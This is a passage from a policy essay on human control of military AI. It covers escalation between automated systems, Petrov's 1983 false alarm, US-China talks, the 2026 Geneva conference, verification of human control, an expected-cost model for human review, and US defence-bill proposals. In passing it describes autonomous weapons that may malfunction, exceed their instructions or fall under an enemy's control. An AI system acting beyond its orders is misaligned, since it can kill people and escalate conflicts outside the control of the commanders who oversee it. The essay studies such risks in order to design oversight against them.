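Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, that technological superiority is not the same as security. New military technologies are complex, hard to understand and likely to interact, so he expects armed forces to lose control of some of them through accidents, unforeseen effects or sabotage. Deterrence does not protect against this, because a threat of retaliation cannot prevent a mistake. Rivals also copy successful weapons and may spend less on safety.

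In the game, a state that drops its checks counts the harm its accidents do to itself but ignores the equal harm they do to its rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes, unusually, that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control. A country need only believe that a fully autonomous force would be more dangerous than one run by the adversary's officers, even if it does not trust them. American officials set a precedent in the early 1960s when they publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

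However, people who want a human decision on every use of force cannot rely on Danzig for support. He thinks that keeping humans in the loop offers little protection, and will offer less as technology advances. If he is right about a particular human check, dropping it would add few accidents, so a state has less reason to keep it.

### When machines react to each other

In 2011 the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, rose above $23 million on Amazon. Two sellers had left their prices to software. The first seller's program always set its price slightly below the second's, while the second's set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Either rule might have worked well enough alone, but together they raised the price by about a quarter in each round.

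Military software could produce a similar spiral much faster. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai worries about exchanges between automated cyber defences, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

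Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. If every reply is 20 per cent stronger than the last attack, the twentieth reply is about 38 times as strong as the first attack, and software might reach that point before an officer has read the first alert. One cautious state can sometimes stop this escalation even if its rival is not cautious. If its systems reply with 80 per cent of the force they received and its rival's reply with 120 per cent, each full round is 4 per cent weaker than the one before, and the exchange dies down. But the cautious state suffers more damage than it inflicts, and its restraint may fail if the rival mistakes a small reply for the start of a larger attack.

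No publicly known war has started this way. But rival states have no equivalent of a stock exchange's circuit breakers, so each would have to build limits into its own systems and would want to know that its rival had done the same.

### Stanislav Petrov and the nuclear case

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because leaders may have only minutes to decide and a mistake could kill millions of people. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it.

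The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) states that the Soviet Union would have retaliated at once if Petrov had passed on the warning as real. That is less certain, since Soviet leaders would still have had to give the order, but they would have had to decide within minutes, at a tense point in the Cold War, based on a confident report.

Petrov later explained that a real first strike would hardly have begun with five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was checking the satellite warning against information the satellites did not use. Engineers could program a computer to wait for radar too, but they could not have programmed it to respond to a cause of false alarms they had not thought of. Petrov could doubt the alarm without knowing what had caused it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* treats his choice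 as a kind of disobedience, and asks whether anyone should build a dangerous system that leaves no room for it.

In the game, nuclear launch probably belongs in the column where accidents do great harm. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little by letting a machine launch at once. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders has a stronger reason to automate. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s, and David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how it considered fully automatic retaliation but decided against it. It built a system called Perimeter, in which officers in a protected bunker would make the final decision if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the officers lost contact with the leadership. They would have known very little about what was happening, but even in an intense arms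 race, Soviet leaders chose to leave the decision to them rather than to a machine.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have issued similar statements, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The agreement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it, such as the kind of warning system that failed in 1983. A president could keep the agreement and still launch because of a machine's false alarm. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, cited by AsiaOne, considers the agreement important but sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. CNAS (2026) recommends that lower-level officials and experts from the two governments discuss AI in nuclear operations, which might cover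 details that a summit leaves out.

Later meetings have produced broader language but few details. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning.

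After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most ambitious claim, that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions.

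The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a military commitment. Even that commitment would permit a great deal of automation. A general who orders an air campaign is "involved" in it even if software later chooses every target, and one drone attack on a supply truck is probably not a "major" operation.

### Proposals from both sides of the Pacific

*Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026) contains more specific proposals. Jiang wrote it with Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

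Sisson proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on its most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack could not easily tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang would forbid AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control so that the two countries cannot use the same term for different amounts of autonomy.

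These proposals suit the game because they cover targets where an accident would be especially harmful and few legitimate missions require a machine to act alone. Defensive cases are more difficult. If software responds to an intrusion by disabling the computers it came from, and one of them belongs to a nuclear command network, the network's owner will see an attack in what the defender considers a reply. Sisson's rule would need to cover automatic replies as well as planned operations.

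A hotline also has limits. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, doubts the value of the existing military crisis line. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman thinks an official Chinese response may take days because officers wait for the top leadership. A line that slow cannot interrupt two programs that attack each other within seconds. It could still help once each side's software had stopped and leaders were deciding whether to retaliate. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

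### What China and Russia do

Outsiders know little about how much China lets its military systems decide. Its officials support human control and also stress AI's growing importance in war. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited American and Israeli strikes on Iran. China also promotes what it calls "human-centered" military AI. But neither China nor the United States joined a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

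China has also defined the weapons at issue very narrowly. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, it listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour by learning. If a weapon needs all five, a drone that finds and attacks people but can be switched off would not count. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its practice in combat is unknown.

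Russia has much recent combat experience but has published little about its rules on human control. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were flying beyond their operators' control. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described another Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, though it can also examine the wreckage. Neither case shows how often Russian commanders let drones choose targets, or what limits they set.

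Jamming pressured both Russian and Ukrainian forces into letting drones finish attacks alone. But Russia also turned to fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. A rival's technology can therefore force an army to change its weapons without forcing it to give up human control.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to start negotiating common rules at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The treaty, which has 128 member countries, restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Stop Killer Robots has counted more than 120 states, most of the world's governments, that support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year.

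The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the agenda on the opening day, during a dispute over observers' rights. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the other delegations met informally to get around its veto.

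Other countries besides Russia also stood in the way. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted rules, but softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with no agreement.

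Negotiators announced a compromise. States will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or a set of optional guidelines. The ICRC regretted the outcome.

In 2028 the experts may be writing rules for forces that already exist, such as the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might still make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public, but none of the three would learn from it what its main rivals were doing.

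### How could one state check another?

Inspection can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states make their choice once a year, and each drops its checks for good once it catches the other cheating. Over ten years, two honest states receive 30 each. A state that cheats from the start and gets caught after one year receives 4 + 9 = 13. If it can hide the cheating for eight years, it receives 32 + 2 = 34, more than the 30 it would get by staying honest. Quick detection could therefore sustain an agreement, unless one year's advantage is enough to win a war.

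Human control is unusually hard to detect. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes how inspectors told them apart with a radiation detector, because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. No similar physical difference separates a drone that waits for human approval from one that doesn't. The same aircraft could do either, and its owner could change the setting after an inspection.

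The closest precedent may be the treaty that bans biological weapons, which still has no formal inspection system after decades of negotiation. Several of the reasons also apply to military AI. Private companies do much of the work, many countries can take part, and civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Inspection could also expose weaknesses. If China learned exactly how an American targeting system worked, it would know how to deceive that system.

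One proposal is for rivals to agree on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or activity logs, they can show each other without giving away too much. Another is to limit the computing power used for military AI, which is easier to measure than a model's behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Such a limit looks least promising for drones, since a small computer can already guide one to its target.

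In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a method that deals more directly with human control. For every attack, the armed force would record the sensor images, the order and the operator's actions. A computer would turn the record into a short code, which the force would immediately give to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but changing any part of the record later would produce a different code. If investigators had doubts about an attack, they could ask for the record and use the code to check that nobody had altered it.

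A force could still leave secret attacks out of the system or fake a record from the start. A genuine record might prove that an officer pressed "approve" but not that they had examined the target. It would be more useful if it also included how long the officer spent on the case and which images they opened.

Where inspection is impossible, Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging the American and Chinese talks as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy between rivals and the risk of accidental escalation without limiting their weapons. An obvious first step would be agreeing on what terms mean. American and Chinese experts have compiled parallel glossaries since 2024, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had not settled on a common one, and that "meaningful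 human control" was missing from the American terms.

Such steps can be enough when each state mainly needs reassurance that the other will keep its checks. They are much less likely to work when a state would gain a large advantage by dropping its checks while its rival keeps them, because it would have a reason to cheat even if it understood its rival perfectly. A promise about nuclear launch needs the least verification, since a state that fears its own accidents has reason to keep the promise whatever its rival does.

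## Criteria for deciding how much to hand to a machine

Having a person review a machine's choices prevents some errors, but the delay causes others. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does. A commander can compare the two kinds with a short calculation, which can't settle every dispute but does show which facts matter most.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and engineers used such lists for decades to divide up work. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives a more exact test for one kind of work, detecting failures. Applying it requires knowing how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and how much benefit or harm follows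 from right and wrong decisions. Under this test, the job goes to whichever has the better expected result.

That test is for choosing between a person and a machine. The version here uses the machine in either case and is for deciding whether to add a person's review. It also accounts for the chance that the review ends too late.

### The expected cost of reviewing and not reviewing

As before, *p* is the chance that the threat is real, and *W* and *M* are the costs of a wrongful engagement and a miss. Three other letters take new meanings:

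- *a* is the rate of wrongful engagement, meaning the share of harmless objects that the machine acts against.
- *b* is the miss rate, meaning the share of real threats that it lets through.
- *q* is the chance that a review ends in time.

If the machine acts alone, the average cost per case is

*L*<sub>m</sub> = (1 − *p*)*aW* + *pbM*.

A timely review changes the error rates, and *A* is the same sum with the reviewed rates. If the review is late, the weapon holds fire and every real threat becomes a miss, at an average cost of *pM*. The average cost with review is therefore

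*L*<sub>h</sub> = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*pM*.

Review is better when *L*<sub>h</sub> is below *L*<sub>m</sub>, which happens when

*q* > (*pM* − *L*<sub>m</sub>) / (*pM* − *A*).

This assumes that *A* is lower than both *L*<sub>m</sub> and *pM*. If a reviewer adds as much harm as they remove even when the review is timely, speeding up the review will not make it worthwhile.

The figures in this table are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and the costs in the two military cases have no unit.

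| | Ship defence | Planned strike | Card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is real (*p*) | 90% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Wrongful engagement rate, machine alone (*a*) | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| The same with timely review | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate, with or without review (*b*) | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Cost of a wrongful engagement (*W*) | 50 | 100 | $10 |
| Cost of a miss (*M*) | 100 | 5 | $100 |
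| Average cost, machine alone (*L*<sub>m</sub>) | 4.75 | 2.20 | $0.16 |
| Average cost, timely review (*A*) | 4.60 | 0.80 | $0.11 |
| Average cost of never acting (*pM*) | 90 | 4 | $0.20 |
| Review is better if it is in time in more than | 99.8% of cases | 56% of cases | 45% of cases |

On the ship, a timely review reduces losses by only 0.15 per alarm, because most alarms are real missiles and the machine already handles them well. A late review increases losses by about 85 compared with a timely one. If the reviewer is late more than about once in 570 alarms, the ship would do better without the review.

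For the planned strike, a wrongful engagement is 20 times as bad as a miss, and review prevents most wrongful engagements, so review is worthwhile even if it finishes late in four cases out of ten. A late review of a fixed building usually just postpones the strike, so *q* is likely to be far above 56 per cent.

The bank has the lowest threshold of the three but still leaves the decision to software, because it has only a fraction of a second at the till and *q* is practically zero. It can do without a review because a timely one would save only five cents a payment, and a wrongly refused customer can try again.

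### What happens when one figure changes

Automation bias weakens the case for reviewing the strike. If reviewers accept most of the software's recommendations, so that the wrongful engagement rate falls only from 10 to 9 per cent, the review must finish in time in 90 per cent of cases to be worthwhile. A staff that wants to benefit from the review therefore has to meet the conditions described earlier for a real check.

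The table also assumes that reviewers never reject a real threat, but in practice they sometimes do. If they reject one valid target in ten, the threshold for the strike rises from 56 to 64 per cent. On the ship, the same error rate would make even an instant review harmful, because rejecting just one real missile in 570 would cancel the benefit.

The result for the ship depends heavily on *p*, the chance that an alarm is real. A value of 90 per cent might fit a warship under attack, but not one on a peacetime visit to a busy port. If only one alarm in 100 is a real missile, the average loss is about 2.5 with the machine acting alone and 1 with the gun switched off. Switching the gun off is better whenever *p* is below about 2.6 per cent. The captain's most important decision is therefore when to turn on the automatic mode, and there may be hours to make it.

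Commanders can also change what happens when a review is late. If the machine's choice stands unless someone vetoes it in time, the average loss becomes *qA* + (1 − *q*)*L*<sub>m</sub>. This is lower than *L*<sub>m</sub> whenever *A* is lower than *L*<sub>m</sub>, even if the reviewer rarely finishes in time, as long as waiting for a veto does not delay the shot. This is why a human on the loop suits a ship's gun.

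This calculation should not be used by itself, partly because it can favor an arrangement that the law forbids. For the planned strike, if half the reviews finish in time, the average loss is 1.5 when the machine's choice stands by default and 2.4 when the weapon holds fire by default. But letting the machine's choice stand would allow a staff to bomb a building they had been too busy to review, which would violate the legal duty to verify targets.

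### What the calculation leaves out

An average error rate does not show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 100 bases use the same software and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that every base fails in the same year is almost zero. If the only possible cause is a faulty update sent to every base, that chance is 1 in 100, although the average number of failures is the same. An armed force might survive one failed base but not 100 on the same day. Human reviewers also make the same mistakes as each other, especially when they read the same database, but replacing many people with copies of one model makes shared mistakes more likely.

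Even a small error rate also produces many errors when a force repeats a decision often enough. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited a government version of the chatbot Grok with contributing to work in Maven. That work helped American forces send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war with Iran. If the illustrative figures for a planned strike applied to 2,000 strikes, about 51 would be wrongful without review and about 16 with it. The figures are invented, so these totals do not estimate what happened in Iran. A commander approving a campaign should still consider the total number of wrongful strikes expected as well as the error rate.

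The harm from a mistake may depend on how another government responds, and a planner could include that response in *W*. If a wrongful strike had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war with a harm of 1,000,000 on the same scale, *W* would rise from 100 to 1,100. Letting the machine choose would then cause an average harm of about 22, more than five times the harm of never striking. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and failing to strike can also lead to a larger war.

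The calculation is useful only for choosing among lawful options, because legal duties can't be traded off against the harms it weighs. In the calculation, a high enough *M* can justify shooting at something that is probably civilian. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may not treat probable civilians as targets just because missing a real enemy would do great harm. An attacker must also take every feasible precaution, so a commander who has time to verify a target can't skip the check because the calculation shows it has only a small benefit.

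Finally, people disagree about *W* and *M* themselves. For the planned strike, with everything else unchanged, the answer ranges from almost never reviewing to always reviewing:

| How bad a wrongful strike is | Review is better if it is in time in more than |
|---|---|
| As bad as a miss | 98% of cases |
| 5 times as bad | 90% of cases |
| 20 times as bad | 56% of cases |
| 40 times as bad | Any share of cases |

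At a ratio of 40 to 1, never striking would be better than letting the machine choose alone. Two officers who accept the same test results can reach opposite conclusions if they use different ratios, and more testing won't settle their disagreement. Santoro recommends that whoever has the authority to set the ratio write it down before the fighting, which would help others see what they were disagreeing with.

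### Criteria that governments and institutions have published

None of the main published standards contains a calculation like this one, but most of their requirements affect one of its terms. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by SIPRI and the ICRC, proposes limits on a weapon's targets, running time and area, along with supervision by a person who can step in and control of the surroundings, for instance with barriers and warnings that keep civilians out. The ICRC now wants much the same requirements in a treaty.

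Restricting the area and the surroundings leaves fewer harmless objects for the weapon to find, which raises *p*. Restricting the targets to easily recognised objects lowers *a*. A short running time keeps both estimates from going out of date. These limits work even when nobody has time to review any of the shots, which makes them more useful for fast weapons than a rule requiring approval. They do less for decision-support systems, whose recommendations may concern any building in a country.

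NATO's 2021 principles cover more kinds of AI but in less detail. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability includes testing each system for an explicit, well-defined use. A force that followed this principle would have to retest a model tested on supply reports before using it to rank targets. Governability includes being able to switch off a system when it behaves in unintended ways.

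Britain's 2022 principles overlap with NATO's but give more attention to people. Under *human-centricity*, the armed forces must consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Under *understanding*, users must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must provide for this from the start.

A buyer could turn either list into useful questions for a supplier. But neither specifies how reliable a weapon must be or how long a reviewer needs, so two allies could follow the same principles and still make opposite choices about the same drone.

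The American assurance terms in NSPM-11 are closer to an engineering specification. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that a robust system keeps working in conditions its makers did not expect, and a steerable one follows the commander's intent. Agencies must also be able to cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and describes plans for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range.

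Robustness is the hardest of these terms to verify, because testers have to imagine conditions that the designers did not. In early tests, Maven's overall success rate of 60 per cent fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. A commander who relied on the overall figure would badly overestimate the system's performance in a winter campaign. Cutting a system off helps only if someone notices the fault in time, and it may be impossible to recall a missile after launch.

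### Proposals for the 2027 US defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set defence policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and to create a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI. In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills that went further, hoping to add their provisions to the 2027 act.

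Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to a numerical test. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition is that the system's error rate not exceed that of trained people doing similar work.

This is a sensible minimum, but a single error rate weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose that in 100 cases, trained operators make 2 wrongful engagements and 10 misses, while a machine makes 6 wrongful engagements and 2 misses. The machine passes, with 8 errors to the operators' 12. But if a wrongful engagement is 20 times as bad as a miss, the operators' errors are as bad as 50 misses and the machine's are as bad as 122. Testers should compare the two rates separately, under the conditions in which the weapon will be used. They should also test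 the machine with a reviewer, since the combination may do better than either alone.

Other senators concentrated on different parts of the problem:

- Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present, and a named commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements.
- Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for extra review.
- Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. With Tom Cotton, he also proposed a study of how AI affects the skills of the people who use it.
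- Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort systems by how much human judgment they need. They would exempt some weapons that the defense secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object.

Gillibrand's rule uses scarce reviewers well, because a second opinion is most valuable where the machine's confidence is lowest. It would not catch every serious mistake, because a recommendation based on a wrong record, as in Minab, can still have high confidence.

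In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons and Reed bill, and parts of Kelly's, into its draft of the 2027 act. Section 1647 of the draft would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility". They would have to understand the setting the weapon operates in, ensure that it complies with the law, and be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That wording permits a human on the loop. The Pentagon would place each system in one of two risk tiers, each with a required level of human judgment, so task-by-task control would become law.

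The section covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Operators would train to question and override the AI's outputs, and an archive would collect failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the staff to carry out the tests.

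The committee also prohibited AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets. It adopted Slotkin's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment but left out her waiver. Omitting the waiver makes the ban stricter, but apparently also removes the comparison with human error rates, leaving "appropriate" as the only standard. Small Wars Journal describes Kelly's provision as putting Directive 3000.09 into law.

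The House version left more to the Pentagon. Its section 1524 would require the department to revise the directive, covering accountability, testing, training and human intervention. But it would extend the directive to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. That would include software like Maven, which current policy does not guarantee.

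Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from former Pentagon officials. A letter described by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to keep the final decision on lethal force with people. Its signers included Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI policy.

None of the bills sets a minimum review time. Just Security questions whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations in a hurry can exercise independent judgment, and notes that the proposals do not address the pace of operations. In the calculation, nobody has therefore set a minimum for *q* or a maximum for the reviewed error rate. A unit that trained its officers well could satisfy section 1647 even if each officer had to review 600 targets a day.

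In July, Just Security thought it highly likely that at least some safeguards would become law, while the Arms Control Association called the Senate provisions' future uncertain. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own draft and the bill the House had passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on how much autonomy unmanned ships need. As of 8 December, both chambers still had to vote on the text and the president had to sign it before any of it could bind the Pentagon.

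### Five questions for a commander

The calculation, its gaps and the published criteria suggest five questions to ask before handing a task to a machine:

1. Does the law, or an agreement with another state, require a person to decide?
2. How long can the decision wait, and did the enemy or the commander's own plan set the deadline?
3. What is the worst a mistake could do, and could anyone undo it in time?
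4. How often is the machine wrong in the conditions it will face, and could one fault repeat across many decisions?
5. Would a reviewer have evidence that the machine did not use, and time to look at it?

If the law requires a person to decide, a person must decide, whatever the answers to the other questions. Otherwise, a person should be in the loop when a review would add something and the decision can wait, or could wait if the commander relaxed a self-imposed deadline. When the decision can't wait, a person on the loop may be enough if tests have shown that the machine works well on a narrow task. If the machine has not passed such tests, the commander should narrow the task until it does or use another method. A machine can act without review of each case when its mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, as long as someone regularly checks a sample.

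Applied to five common tasks, the questions lead to different levels of control:

| Task | Time available | Worst likely mistake | What a reviewer can add | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Hours to weeks | A unit runs out of fuel or ammunition | Little on routine orders, much on who goes short | Sample routine orders; a person decides who goes short |
| Cyber defence | Seconds to hours | Vital services go down, or a rival sees an attack | Little at first, more once the attack has slowed | On the loop inside the force's own network; in the loop outside it |
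| Missile defence | Seconds to a few minutes | The ship shoots down an airliner or a friendly aircraft | Knowledge of nearby air traffic, mostly beforehand | A person turns on automatic mode, then stays on the loop |
| Planned strikes | Hours to days | Many civilians die and the war spreads | Recent images and other independent evidence | In the loop for each target |
| Nuclear launch | Minutes to days | Millions of people die | Doubt about a warning, and political judgment | People decide; no machine can launch |

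**Logistics** looks like the easiest case, and it belongs in the part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table where automation has the advantage. Software can order oil filters without human approval. But if two brigades each need 600 shells and the depot has only 800, someone with authority has to decide which brigade takes the greater risk, even if software can predict how fast each will fire. Small errors also matter if they repeat. A program that orders slightly too few of one engine part could ground aircraft at every base in the same month, so staff should check totals as well as individual orders.

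In **cyber defence**, the right level of human control depends more on what the software is allowed to do than on how well it detects attacks. Suppose an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, the software reacts wrongly to 10 per cent of false alarms and misses 5 per cent of real attacks, and a missed attack does 50 units of harm. If the software can only disconnect one computer for ten minutes, a wrongful reaction might do 2 units of harm. Even if a timely human review cut wrongful reactions to 2 per cent of false alarms, it would have to be in time in 99 per cent of cases to do better than the software alone. If the software could shut down a military hospital's whole network, and doing so wrongly did 2,000 units of harm, never responding would be better than letting it respond alone. A force could start by allowing only the small response and permit larger ones as the software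 proves reliable, much as Utah does with its AI prescriber.

Any action that reaches into another country's network needs a person's approval, because a defensive response can look like an attack. Waiting for approval will sometimes let an intruder escape, but disconnecting the force's own computers usually allows enough time to get it.

The level of human control over missile defence should change with the ship's situation. Near an airport in peacetime, most approaching objects are harmless, so automatic fire should stay off. During an attack in open water, the crew can switch it on and keep a veto. Sea-skimming missiles are easier for a machine to recognise than ballistic missiles near an air base, where friendly aircraft also fly. A crew with a minute to decide should use that time to look for evidence from outside the system, such as a nearby ship's view of the same aircraft.

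Review is most useful for a **planned strike**, provided the reviewer looks at new information. A short check may have to be enough when the target is a rocket launcher about to drive away, but it is hard to justify when the target is a house.

No country could test a nuclear launch system against real attacks, because there have been none. Suppose a country receives one serious false warning a year and its machine mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for a real attack. Even at that low error rate, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5 per cent. Confirming the 1 in 1,000 figure would take thousands of realistic false warnings, including kinds that no engineer has imagined. Machines can still help by comparing sensor readings and finding reasons to doubt an alarm.

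### Where the three views still disagree

People who hold the three views could accept much of this table. The case for commercial speed does not depend on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Most people who want a human to decide on the use of force do not object to software that orders oil filters, and the ICRC's proposals would allow guns that shoot down missiles. The three groups disagree mainly about planned strikes and drones that search for targets far behind the front.

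A commander might want to send a Hornet drone to destroy supply trucks on a road 60 miles behind Russian lines. If jamming will cut the drone's link, no one can review its choices, so *q* is zero. The commander can either let the drone choose a truck itself or not send it.

Someone who wants to field AI at commercial speed would probably send it. The trucks supply an army that is killing Ukrainians every day, and developers can use reports of mistakes to improve the software within weeks. On this view, waiting for perfect tests also leads to deaths, and critics tend to leave those deaths out of the comparison.

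Someone who wants a human to decide on every use of force would not send the machine, even if tests showed few errors. An ordinary truck may be civilian, and no human has decided to kill its driver. The ICRC's proposed rules would also forbid the mission, because an ordinary truck is not military by nature. Lowering *a* would address the worry about civilian trucks but not the objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

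Someone who decides how much human control each task needs would ask who uses the road. The mission might be acceptable if the army knows that only military traffic uses it, the drone flies for 20 minutes, and tests in similar conditions included civilian vehicles. It would not be acceptable if farmers use the road too. The army may not have this information, and a commander who badly wants to stop the trucks may be too ready to believe that no civilians use the road.

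The three also differ over what to do when nobody knows the error rates. Hegseth's approach favours using the system and learning from experience, the ICRC would ban it as unpredictable, and Directive 3000.09 would have the armed services test it first. Measuring the rates before a war would reduce this disagreement, though enemy action might change them soon after fighting began.
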